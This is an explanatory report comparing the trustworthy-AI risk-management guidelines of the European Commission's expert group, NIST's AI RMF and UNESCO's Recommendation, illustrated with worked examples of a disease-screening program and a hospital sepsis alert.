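# Managing the Risks of AI in Real-World Use: The Trustworthy-AI Guidelines of the European Commission's Expert Group, NIST and UNESCO

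## The three guidelines and what they mean by safety and risk

Trustworthy-AI guidelines are sets of principles and working methods for people who build, buy, use or regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Three of the most widely cited come from public bodies: the European Commission's expert group, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. All three are based on the idea that safety needs managing for as long as a system is in use. People have to work out what could go wrong, judge how likely and how bad it would be, choose safeguards to match, and keep monitoring the system once it is running.

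### Who wrote them and with what force

The High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), an independent panel, wrote the oldest of the three guidelines. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). These HLEG Guidelines are not binding, and they include a notice that the views are the group's own and not an official position of the Commission. The group describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements for it, with an assessment list for checking them. Organisations tested the list between June and December 2019. In July 2020 the group issued the final version, called ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist for developers (who build a system) and deployers (who put it to use).

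In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress directed NIST to produce a resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST published it in 2023 as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to the overview page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The AI RMF is voluntary and applies to any sector. Its core consists of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Where a regulator or an industry already has rules on risk, NIST tells organisations to follow those. NIST also says that using the framework will not by itself change an organisation's culture or incentives.

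UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the widest political backing of the three. UNESCO's member states adopted it at the General Conference on 23 November 2021. States apply it "on a voluntary basis", through laws or other measures that suit their constitutions, and do not ratify it as they would a treaty. The Recommendation primarily addresses governments, both as users of AI and as the authorities that regulate it. It also gives companies and other private bodies ethical guidance and a basis for assessing their own systems. UNESCO later developed this basis into a questionnaire, the Ethical Impact Assessment.

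None of the three guidelines creates a duty that a court could enforce against a careless developer. In Europe, such duties came only with the EU AI Act. In practice, the guidelines differ in who has to act. A hospital or a bank can start using the AI RMF or ALTAI on its own, whereas most of the UNESCO Recommendation affects them only once a government acts on it.

All three guidelines cover much the same subject matter. NIST defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of given objectives, with varying degrees of autonomy. UNESCO declined to fix a single definition, reasoning that it would have to change with the technology, and described the ethically important features of AI systems instead. A credit-scoring model, a chatbot and a program that reads X-rays would all count as AI systems. UNESCO also considers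 a system's whole life, from research and design through use and maintenance to disassembly.

### Three wordings of safety

Safety is only one of several concerns in each text. The expert group's guidelines include "technical robustness and safety" as one of seven requirements, alongside others such as human oversight, privacy and accountability. NIST lists "safe" as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system and covers security, reliability, privacy and fairness separately. The UNESCO Recommendation includes "safety and security" as one of ten principles.

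The expert group treats safety as an engineering matter that overlaps heavily with whether a system works properly. In the European Commission's summary, a safe system is accurate, reliable and reproducible, and has a fall-back plan for when something goes wrong. These requirements are meant to minimise and prevent harm, including unintended harm.

NIST took its definition of safety from an international technical standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723. A safe system must not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This list is narrow. A recruitment tool that turns down qualified women endangers nobody's life or property, so it could pass as safe and still fail badly on fairness, which NIST treats separately. Somebody also has to specify the "defined conditions", and the definition doesn't cover how a system behaves outside them. NIST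 leaves that problem mainly to robustness, the ability of a system to maintain its performance in varied circumstances and to limit harm to people even in unexpected settings.

UNESCO uses the broadest and strictest wording. It equates safety risks with "unwanted harms" and security risks with vulnerabilities to attack, and says both should be "addressed, prevented and eliminated throughout the life cycle of AI systems". The biased recruitment tool would plausibly count as a safety problem, since UNESCO's idea of harm includes harm to human rights.

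NIST takes nearly the opposite view on eliminating risk. It argues that trying to remove negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some incidents and failures will happen whatever an organisation does. An organisation that expects otherwise spreads its money and staff over trivial problems and has less left for the grave ones. UNESCO's side has a good answer, which is that the organisation deciding which risks to accept is often not the one that suffers the harm. NIST itself notes that any remaining risk falls directly on users and affected communities. Treating every remaining harm as a shortfall requires the organisation to explain it.

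In practice, UNESCO and NIST differ less than their verbs suggest. UNESCO also calls for risk assessment wherever harm is possible, refers elsewhere to measures to "mitigate" risks, and expects people to settle conflicts between its principles case by case, guided by proportionality. NIST says development and deployment should stop where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until people can manage the risks. UNESCO's "eliminated" is compatible with most of what NIST recommends if it is read as an aim, but as an operating rule it would stop nearly every system in use, since hardly any has a failure rate of zero.

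### The vocabulary of risk

The argument about elimination depends on distinguishing a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. UNESCO's text also conflates them when it uses "safety risks" to mean harms. An icy front step illustrates the differences.

| Term | Meaning | The icy step |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition or behaviour that could lead to harm | Ice on the step |
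| Harm | Damage to people, groups, property, rights, society or the environment | A visitor's broken wrist |
| Likelihood | How probable the harmful event is | How often someone slips |
| Severity | How bad the consequences are | A bruise, a fracture or a head injury |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity taken together | Frequent slips with some fractures |
| Safeguard | A measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe | Salt, or a handrail |
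| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards | The slips that still happen on salted ice |

Suppose visitors cross the step 400 times in a winter, one crossing in 100 ends in a slip, and one slip in 20 breaks a bone. That makes four slips and 0.2 fractures a winter, or one fracture every five years. Salt reduces the slips to one crossing in 400. The residual risk is then one slip a winter and one fracture every twenty years. A handrail reduces the severity instead, because people slip about as often but catch themselves.

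Multiplying likelihood by severity is only one way to measure risk. NIST calls risk a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but gives no formula. Following ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, NIST also counts events with good consequences, which it calls opportunities. The harms it lists can affect individuals, groups, society, the environment and the planet. NIST wants providers to document residual risk so that they have to think through what they are releasing and users know what they are exposed to.

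### Why the conditions of use stay uncertain

Someone who puts an AI system into open use often doesn't know what inputs it will receive or what people will do with its outputs, whereas the owner of an icy step can see the ice and knows roughly who will visit.

Much of the trouble comes from *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it meets in use. Let x be an input, such as an X-ray, and y the correct answer, such as whether the patient has the disease. Distribution shift means that the joint probability distribution of the test data, P_test(x, y), differs from that of the cases in use, P_use(x, y). Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), either factor, or both, can change. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a hospital buys a new scanner that produces grainier images. The relation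 between input and answer can also change, as when a pattern of spending that used to indicate fraud becomes normal behaviour. This is called *concept drift* when it develops over time. *Drift* in general is any distribution shift that builds up after release.

A shift can cause harm even when the system performs exactly as it did in the laboratory. Suppose a screening program catches 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. A developer tests it at a specialist clinic where one patient in ten is ill. Out of 10,000 patients, it flags 900 of the 1,000 sick and 450 of the 9,000 healthy, so two-thirds of the flags are right. A deployer then installs it in general practice, where one patient in a hundred is ill. Out of 10,000 patients there, it flags 90 of the 100 sick and 495 of the 9,900 healthy, so only about 15% of the flags are right. The program is the same,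 but the disease is rarer among the people it screens, so more healthy people go on to needless and perhaps risky follow-up tests.

NIST lists several versions of this problem among the ways AI differs from ordinary software. Training data may never have represented the intended use well, or may become outdated after release, and AI systems may need more frequent maintenance because of drift. The "ground truth", the correct answers against which to check a system, may also be unavailable or may not exist. The general practice in the example would notice a fall in its share of correct flags only if somebody recorded the later diagnoses.

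Many current systems also give variable outputs. A language model usually generates text by drawing each next word at random from a set of weighted options, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a harmful one the next. Suppose a harmful answer turns up once in 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of showing no problem, yet a service with a million conversations a day would produce around 100 harmful answers a day. NIST adds that it is hard to predict what kinds of failures large pre-trained models will have, as well as how many, which leaves testers unsure what to test for.

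Users add uncertainty because their behavior changes over time. NIST warns that people may assume an AI system works well in every setting, and that they often think it more objective than a human. A clinician who checked every flag in the first month may check only one in ten by the sixth, so most of the protection those checks provided is lost without anyone having decided to remove it. In some perceptual tasks, the system can amplify its user's bias until the two together decide worse than either would alone. People also use systems for purposes the developer never intended, and developers often do not know how customers use their products. People subject to a system's decisions adapt too. Job applicants, for instance, can work out which phrases raise their score in a screening tool.

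Adversaries are people who try to make a system fail and adapt their methods to do so. They may feed it inputs designed to mislead it, tamper with its training data, or extract the model through the interface that customers use. A failure that chance would produce once in a million inputs can happen on every attempt once an attacker has found and shared the right input, so a good record is weak evidence that failures will remain unlikely. The field's terminology is not yet settled. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures that focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It is taking comments until 18 December.

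### Where each text stands in late 2026

The HLEG Guidelines remain as the group presented them in 2019, with ALTAI as the tool for applying them. The NIST and UNESCO guidelines are less settled, in both cases because US policy has changed.

NIST always meant to revise the AI RMF. It promised a formal review no later than 2028 and set up a numbering system in which a minor revision would make the next version 1.1 and a major one 2.0. It has also added to the framework without altering it. According to the main page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST released a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

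NIST is revising the AI RMF for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary*. In August 2026 NIST's website still carried a notice that the revision was in progress, and version 1.0 remains the text to use. Websites that announce an "AI RMF 2.0" without citing a NIST publication are not reliable. It is hard to tell how much the revision will change. The definitions of risk and safety mention none of the three subjects and could stay the same word for word. The advice to assemble demographically diverse teams seems at risk of removal, and perhaps so does the attention to the environmental impact of computing. Removing such passages would leave the method intact, but its users would be prompted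 to look for fewer kinds of harm.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, explains that federal agencies must now use "super intelligence" or "SI" for the same technologies in their non-statutory documents, but need not change existing ones. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated the day after the order, therefore lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, though the framework's successor may well have a different one.

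The UNESCO Recommendation is unchanged, but one of the states it addresses is about to leave the organization. In July 2025, the United States announced that it would withdraw from UNESCO on 31 December 2026 and remain a full member until then (U.S. State Department, 2025). It objected to the admission of Palestine as a member state and to what it called an "outsized focus" on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which the Recommendation cites among the objectives that AI policy should serve. Cottiero and Haggard (2025) point out in *Here We Go Again* that both Democratic and Republican administrations have opposed Palestine's admission since 2011. The withdrawal has little legal effect on AI because the U.S. commitment to the Recommendation was only ever voluntary. The United States was outside UNESCO when the other states adopted the text in 2021, and rejoined in 2023. The loss is political,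 since many of the largest AI developers are American and their government will no longer be among those that UNESCO asks to put the principles into practice.

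## Risk management as a repeating process

The screening program from the specialist clinic could pass a fair check before release and still fail in general practice. Such failures are the main reason the expert group, NIST and UNESCO all reject relying on a single check before release. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI RMF, gives another reason: some risks are hidden early in a system's life and grow as the system adapts, so a measurement from one stage may not hold at the next.

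All three also call for a check before release. In the foreword to UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), Gabriela Ramos, a senior official of the agency, complains that generative AI products reached the market before anyone had full assurances of their safety. A repeating process can become an excuse for such early releases, because a company can promise to keep fixing its product afterward.

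### The four NIST functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which are broken down into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a condition that an organisation should bring about but does not prescribe how. NIST says the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order, though it expects most organisations to start with Govern and then move to Map.

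*Govern* covers the organisation as a whole and runs alongside the other functions. The organisation starts from the laws that apply to it, its aims and its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will bear to reach those aims. It then decides who is responsible for each system and how often to review it. Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. Govern 1.5 covers planning for monitoring and the frequency of reviews. Govern 1.6 covers an inventory of AI systems, which is needed because nobody can reassess a system they have forgotten about. NIST's *Govern*, part of a playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, explains that a good inventory lets staff find out quickly when they last refreshed a model or how many users it affects. The records from this function are the policies, the list of roles and the inventory. At the general practice,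 the partners put one doctor in charge of the program and schedule a review every six months. They also decide that at least one flag in four must be correct, because the follow-up test carries risks.

In *Map*, the organisation works out what the system is for and what it could do to people, drawing on experience with similar systems, public incident reports and the views of people outside the project team. Under Map 1.1 it records the intended purpose, the users, the relevant laws and the settings in which the system will run. Under Map 2.2 it adds the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output, and under Map 5.1 it estimates the likelihood and size of each impact. These records should be enough for an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The practice could spot its problem at this stage without running any tests. Once the partners write down how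 rare the disease is among their patients, they can calculate that only about 15% of flags would be correct, well short of one in four. They could drop the project, but they choose to ask the developer for a stricter setting.

In *Measure*, the organisation chooses ways to measure the risks listed in Map, starting with the most significant. Under Measure 1.1 it also writes down which risks it will not or cannot measure, so that nobody mistakes an untested risk for one that tested well. Measure 2.3 calls for testing under conditions similar to actual use. Measure 3.3 gives users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes, and their reports inform later measurements. The organisation records the test sets, metrics and results. Suppose the practice runs the stricter version on its past patient records and finds that it catches 80% of sick patients, down from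 90%, and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones, down from 5%. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of them sick, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 198, so about 29% of its flags would be correct.

In *Manage*, the organisation decides what to do about the risks it has mapped and measured. Under Manage 1.1 it reconsiders whether to proceed, using the test results. Under Manage 1.3 it can reduce a serious risk, transfer it (for example to an insurer), avoid it or accept it. It documents the residual risk under Manage 1.4, and under Manage 2.4 it makes somebody responsible for switching the system off if results don't match the intended use.

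The practice has now met its limit on false alarms, but at the stricter setting the program misses 20 of the 100 sick patients, up from 10 at the old one. Some of those 20 may ignore early symptoms because the program cleared them. The partners have to go back to Map and rate that harm again, and they might tell doctors to refer anyone with symptoms whatever the result. A team that went through the functions only once would not notice that reducing false alarms had increased the risk of missed illness.

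NIST lets each organisation decide how thoroughly to carry out this process and how often to repeat it. A company that applies every subcategory and reviews its systems monthly can truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF, and so can one that picks a handful of subcategories and reviews every five years. This flexibility makes the framework usable for a small practice as well as a bank, but it also means that there is no minimum.

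### The expert group's and UNESCO's versions

The HLEG Guidelines set out a much less detailed process. They say that trustworthy AI is about continuously identifying requirements, evaluating solutions and improving outcomes throughout a system's life, and "not about ticking boxes". The seven requirements stay the same, but what each one involves depends on the use, so a team has to work that out for every system. It then chooses a technical or organisational solution, checks whether it works, and reports and justifies any later changes. When two requirements conflict, as accuracy and privacy sometimes do, the people who decide between them should record their reasons and keep reviewing the decision.

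Despite the warning against box-ticking, the tool that followed, ALTAI, is what the European Commission calls a "dynamic self-assessment checklist". A team in a hurry could complete it in one afternoon and file it away. The checklist helps only if two things happen that it can't guarantee, which are that a "no" leads to a change in the system and that somebody asks the same question again after the system changes.

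UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment is a cycle built around buying AI systems. It is mainly for the officials who procure them, although companies can use it too. UNESCO wants officials to begin before the purchase by describing the problem, checking that the project involves neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, and asking whether AI is a proportionate solution. During the purchase, the answers help them select a supplier and draft the contract. UNESCO calls the assessment a "living document", and officials reopen it at regular intervals after deployment because the answers may have changed.

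Officials often can't answer all of an assessment's questions themselves. In one of UNESCO's examples, a team wants to buy a system but neither owns the data nor knows exactly what the system will look like. It can complete most of the project description, the proportionality screening and part of the section on governance. It can send most of the other questions to bidders, whose answers may count in the selection, or wait until it has chosen a supplier. In a second example, the team supplies its own database of images, so it can also answer most of the questions about privacy and some of those about data quality and bias. If a project extends an earlier one, the team has to say whether there was a previous assessment and which features have changed since. This is a practical way to make people repeat an assessment, because they can concentrate on the differences.

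A buyer such as a ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it can still reject a bidder who won't answer its questions. Afterwards it has only the rights the contract gives it, so a reassessment in the second year may achieve little if the supplier has no duty to cooperate. UNESCO suggests writing requirements into contracts but sets no interval for later reviews.

### The common ancestor

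The cycle is older than modern AI guidelines. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, describes a process for any organisation and any kind of risk. The organisation sets the context and criteria, identifies and analyses its risks, treats them, and monitors and reviews the results. It consults people and keeps records throughout. NIST adopted the 2018 edition's definition of risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk".

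*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) traces how this approach developed further. ISO/IEC 23894 adapted the general risk-management standard to AI, NIST organized risk management into four functions, and ISO/IEC 42001 placed these practices inside the "Plan-Do-Check-Act" cycle already used in quality and information security standards. Article 9 of the EU AI Act also requires a risk-management system for high-risk AI. The argument that the HLEG Guidelines and the UNESCO assessment share this origin rests on similarity. Both start from rights and ethical principles and use the steps of risk management to apply them.

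| Step in ISO 31000 | AI RMF | HLEG Guidelines | Ethical Impact Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the context | Map 1 | Tailor the list to the use case | Project description |
| Set risk criteria | Map 1.5, risk tolerance | No separate step | Banned uses, proportionality |
| Identify and analyse risks | Map 5, Measure | Questions under seven requirements | Impacts under each principle |
| Treat risks | Manage 1 | Technical and organisational methods | Design changes, contract terms |
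| Monitor and review | Measure 3, Manage 4 | Continuous evaluation | Review at regular intervals |
| Consult | Govern 5 | Stakeholder involvement | Plans for stakeholder engagement |
| Keep records | In every function | Answers and reasons for trade-offs | Completed form, ideally public |

The HLEG Guidelines lack a step for deciding in advance how much risk is too much. A team can identify a harm and adopt a safeguard without first saying what result would be good enough, which makes it easy to declare success afterwards.

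ISO 31000, the earlier standard behind this process, is also biased towards the organisation doing the assessment. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and in practice those are usually the organisation's own. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, this hardly affects the recruiter's objectives unless the applicant sues. NIST's wider list of harms partly corrects this bias, but the organisation still assesses those harms itself.

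An outside body can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, an option that NIST does not provide. Dhiman notes that a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. This sets a minimum pace for reviewing the organisation's processes, but not for retesting any particular system.

### What should start a new round

If a system changes at a random moment, an annual review will catch the change six months later on average. Organisations therefore also need to start a new review immediately after certain events, and the texts support at least five: a changed model, new users, a new setting, an incident and a change in the law.

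Model changes are likely to be the most frequent. In its playbook, NIST links the timing of impact assessments to how often a system is updated, and suggests that staff communicate and acknowledge "substantial" changes. It doesn't define "substantial", so a developer could pass off a retrained model as a routine patch. Rerunning a sample of the old tests would help show whether a change is substantial. A deployer may also get a new model without doing anything, when the supplier of an online service replaces the model it runs on. Manage 3.2 accordingly includes pre-trained models in regular monitoring.

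The organisation returns to Map when the system gets new users or a new setting, even if the code has not changed. A law firm's drafting tool, for example, becomes a different use case once the firm opens it to clients, who are much less likely than lawyers to notice an invented court ruling.

An incident calls for repairs, and it is also evidence of how accurate the earlier risk assessment was. If the assessment left out the harm, it may have missed others too. If it listed the harm as very rare, that estimate may need correcting. Near-misses provide the same evidence with less harm, and NIST suggests checking that operators have a way to report them.

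The law can change while the system and its users stay the same. Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to ban, from 2 December 2026, certain uses of AI to produce non-consensual intimate imagery, which gave providers of image generators a reason to reassess products they had not altered. The same deal postponed the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. In the United States, Colorado's original AI Act recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced the statute in 2026.

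Drift doesn't happen on a particular date, so an organisation has to set its own trigger for a new round of risk management. It can decide in advance how far performance may move from its level at release, a question in NIST's playbook, and start a new round when the change exceeds that limit.

Few of these events require repeating every step. The response to a new law starts with Govern, and the response to a new model starts mainly with Measure, although the results may require other steps too. UNESCO wants the detail of an assessment to be proportionate to a project's scale, urgency and expected impacts. The same rule makes sense for repeat assessments, because a small team that has to redo the full questionnaire after every patch will probably start copying its previous answers.

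### Profiles

The four functions are general enough to suit a bank or a waterworks, so they include little about the risks specific to either. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes how to adapt them. A use-case profile applies the functions to one setting, such as hiring, based on that setting's requirements, resources and risk tolerance. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity common to many sectors, as the Generative AI Profile does.

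In temporal profiles, an organisation describes how it manages AI risk now (the current profile) and how it wants to manage it (the target profile). It then draws up a plan to close the gaps. If it writes a new current profile a year later, it can see which gaps remain. NIST prescribes no format, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers one in its *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*. Organisations using the template state the system's key capabilities and expected conditions of use, consider listing what falls outside the scope, and specify whether the profile is current or target.

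NIST is developing a profile for critical infrastructure, including energy, water and transportation, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Sheh and Stanley set out the plan on 7 April in *Concept Note* (2026). Operators in these sectors need deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output), graceful degradation (performance declines gradually instead of collapsing) and fail-safe operation. Many have old equipment and widely scattered sites.

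A profile could add detail to Measure 2.6, under which every organisation should demonstrate that its system can fail safely. A chatbot may only need to decline to answer, but doing nothing could be dangerous for a system that controls pumps at a waterworks, which might instead need to hand over to a simple controller that keeps the pressure steady. Sheh and Stanley's examples include robots and vehicles with deterministic fail-safe controllers, and plant monitoring that watches for changes "outside verified regions of validity". An operator with such monitoring knows the range of conditions in which the system's test results hold, and can reassess the system when conditions leave that range.

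The profile is still only a plan, with no thresholds or selected subcategories. Sheh and Stanley are still asking operators for use cases and for points where existing guidance is confusing or contradictory. Determinism looks like the hardest requirement to meet, because the examples also include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks by themselves, and many agents run on language models, whose outputs vary. For those agents, the concept note mentions tested and verified guardrails. These can restrict an agent's actions without making its reasoning predictable.

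### Where the cycle breaks

The planned profile should also help operators tell their suppliers what they need. This points to a weakness in the whole approach, because the cycle works best when one organisation understands the system, sees its effects and can change it. With AI, often the developer understands the system while the deployer sees its effects.

NIST warns that deployers may not realise their use carries risks the developer never considered. In the screening case, the developer can truthfully say that it tested the program, and the practice can say that it bought a tested program, but nobody has tested it on the practice's patients. NIST holds that everyone involved shares responsibility, and under Govern 2.1 each organisation documents its roles and lines of communication, but this doesn't settle who should act first. The expert group is more specific. Developers apply the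 requirements in design and development, deployers make sure the systems they use meet them, and end users should be able to ask that both do so. UNESCO recommends open discussions between buyer and provider but leaves the division of work to the buyer.

Responsibilities remain unsettled during incidents, when delay does the most damage. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on incident management in May 2026. NIST's November bulletin on the findings, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

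Even a clear division of work fails if the supplier withholds information. A developer may not disclose how it measured risk, or may have used measures that don't fit the deployer's situation. NIST's playbook suggests policies that call for transparency about training data, algorithms, assumptions and limitations, and for thorough testing of outside systems. Govern 6.2 adds contingency plans for failures in high-risk outside systems. UNESCO relies on questions to bidders and on contracts, and the expert group wanted procurement departments to check for trustworthy AI when buying systems.

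These remedies favour large buyers. A national health service can make disclosure a condition of sale, while a general practice usually has to take the standard contract. Common templates would help small buyers, since a supplier could answer the same questions once for everyone. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST released a first draft of templates for public AI documentation in July 2026, took comments until 16 September, and plans to pass the final draft to a standards body. Meanwhile, a small deployer can test the system on its own cases, record what it doesn't know, or decline to buy. NIST points out that missing information doesn't show whether the risk is high or low.

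A review can produce accurate findings and still change nothing, for example because the reviewers report to the manager whose product they are reviewing, or deliver their report too late to move the launch date. NIST suggests separating testers from developers and letting them report through a risk function or directly to executives, partly to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a project that has already cost a lot. It also recommends "effective challenge", in which experts question design decisions and have the authority and standing to change them. A central question in the playbook is whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to modify, limit or stop the use of the AI. The expert group assigned critical concerns to top management. UNESCO encourages governments to publish completed assessments, which at least lets outsiders see when officials have ignored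 a finding.

Except for publication, these measures depend on the goodwill of the executives who set up the review, who may also want the product on the market. Deployers usually can't alter a supplier's model, so they can only restrict it or stop using it, and if they stop, they need an alternative. Under Manage 2.1, organisations consider workable non-AI methods when they plan how to manage risks, and it makes sense to keep such a method available once the AI system is in use. If the general practice has let its old screening procedure lapse, the doctor in charge can still switch the program off, but patients will then get no screening.

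## Identifying harms in a particular use

Tests and safeguards protect people mainly from harms that somebody has thought of. If an assessor omits a harm from the initial list, an organisation can carry out every later step carefully and still leave people exposed to it.

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Every 15 minutes the software reads each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results from the electronic record and calculates a score. If the score passes a threshold, it sends an alert to the nurse's phone. The nurse examines the patient and may call a doctor, who decides whether to order tests and antibiotics. The developer trained the software on records from other hospitals.

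From this description alone, most people would quickly see that the software may produce wrong outputs, either by missing a sick patient or by raising a false alarm. To find other problems, the assessor has to look at the staff who respond to the alerts, the data behind the score and the patients who never trigger an alert.

### Describing the setting

In the Map function, NIST has organisations record much more than a system's purpose and users. Under Map 3.2, the hospital lists the costs of errors, including non-monetary ones such as interrupting a nurse who is giving out medicines. Under Map 3.4 and 3.5, it works out how staff will learn to use the alert and who will oversee it, and may find that the night shift has one doctor for four wards. Map 4 covers outside components, and Map 5.2 calls for regular contact with people who can report unanticipated effects.

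Impacts are also hard to foresee because, as NIST points out, early design decisions can change how a system behaves. For example, the developer of the sepsis alert had to mark which past patients had sepsis, and may have done so from the moment a doctor ordered antibiotics. Those orders are easy to extract from records, but the software could then learn to recognise a doctor's suspicion instead of the disease, and its alerts would tend to arrive when the doctor had already acted. Nurses could not learn this from the product description, and the developer might never see it happen on a ward.

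NIST suggests incident reports and other sources but gives no procedure for turning them into a list of harms. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several software tools that can help with the search, including AHA!, which uses language models to write examples of harm to particular groups, and Farsight, which finds incident reports similar to the prompt a developer is writing. RiskLens itself ranks past incidents by how closely their technical, operational and user-facing attributes match those of a new product. This could lead the hospital to an incident in which bank staff had learned to ignore a fraud alert, which a search for "sepsis" would miss.

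### Questions from the expert group and UNESCO

The expert group wants a fundamental rights impact assessment done before anyone starts its checklist. In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), it suggests questions about discrimination, the rights of the child, personal data, and freedom of expression and assembly. For a sepsis alert, the question about expression and assembly probably won't reveal any harms. The question about discrimination covers age, which is useful because older patients with sepsis may have no fever, so the software could miss them more often. The question about children is useful too, because a healthy small child has a faster pulse than an adult, and software trained on adults could raise constant false alarms on the children's ward.

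In ALTAI, the expert group looks beyond wrong outputs and asks whether users might over-rely on the system, whether it could de-skill the workforce, and whether its operation could "invalidate the data or assumptions it was trained on". In the hospitals that supplied the training data, nurses may have taken extra readings mainly when a patient worried them, so frequent readings were themselves a sign of danger. Once the alert is in use, nurses may take more readings from everyone to keep the score up to date, or delay entering a borderline temperature to avoid another alarm. The alert then causes concept drift, because the same readings no longer indicate the same danger, and the score becomes less reliable.

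Many of ALTAI's other questions begin with "Did you". One, for example, is whether the team put measures in place to keep its data representative. A team can truthfully answer yes without identifying anyone who might be harmed. These questions are more useful if the assessor also asks what would happen, and to whom, if the measure failed. The expert group recommends a multidisciplinary team, and its examples of members include data scientists, front-end staff, lawyers and managers. The examples don't include the people the system makes decisions about, although a later question covers the participation of the widest possible range of stakeholders.

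UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment starts with a project description. The team states who the users are and how competent they are, whether they can opt out of the system's output or correct it, whether the system serves a critical function, and whether the deployment is a pilot or widespread. The team then lists the outside models and data that the system depends on, along with the risk each one brings. UNESCO's example is a ready-made language component that reproduces biases the project cannot control. The hospital could add the laboratory's computer system and the feed from the electronic record. If the feed stalls, the software may go on scoring old readings, and staff will see no alerts, just as they would if every patient were well.

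UNESCO then asks for a plan to involve stakeholders. The team identifies the groups the system is most likely to affect, including those with the greatest need for it and those with the least power to influence it. It also states why it is consulting them, how much their input can change the project, and which activities will help find possible impacts. Beforehand, team members reflect on how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. On a hospital ward, sedated patients and patients who don't speak the local language greatly need the sepsis alert but have almost no influence over it. The hospital could consult former sepsis patients, relatives, interpreters and night nurses instead.

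UNESCO sorts the people and things a system could affect into primary, secondary and unexpected parties. Primary parties interact with the system directly, and include developers and buyers as well as nurses and patients. Secondary parties are affected through someone else. They include a patient's family, or the patient in the next bed whose nurse has gone to check a false alarm. UNESCO says that unexpected parties are hard to identify in advance, and uses the category to brainstorm extreme or unlikely cases. At the hospital, these might include nurses whose managers start to discipline them for responding slowly to alerts. The team then records positive and negative impacts under each of UNESCO's principles and rates them. UNESCO says that its questions are not exhaustive, especially early in a project.

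### Methods from safety engineering

The questionnaires prompt people to think about particular subjects but don't require them to examine the system part by part. Engineers have methods for doing this.

The older of the two main methods is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that experts first list the functions of a component or the steps of a process, then ask how each could fail, what effects this would have and what might cause it. They usually rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings into a Risk Priority Number that ranks the failures. For the sepsis alert, the data could arrive late or belong to the wrong patient, the phone could have a flat battery, or the alert could go to a nurse whose shift has ended. A team answering broad questions about autonomy and fairness could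 easily overlook such faults.

FMEA is much weaker at identifying harms that occur when every part works as intended. Suppose the software sends alerts at the agreed threshold and the phones deliver them, but most of the alerts are false, so busy nurses stop hurrying to respond. A patient with a true alert then waits for treatment, even though no component has failed.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is for cases like this. It grew out of an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson, according to which most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains. The analysis starts from the losses that people want to prevent and works backwards:

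1. The team names a loss, such as a death that earlier treatment would have prevented.
2. It identifies hazards that could lead to the loss, such as a patient who has sepsis and is not receiving treatment.
3. It draws the control structure, which shows who or what directs whom and what information comes back. Here the software prompts the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor, the doctor treats the patient, and new readings return to the software.
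4. It examines each control action for four ways of being unsafe: somebody does not take it when needed, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
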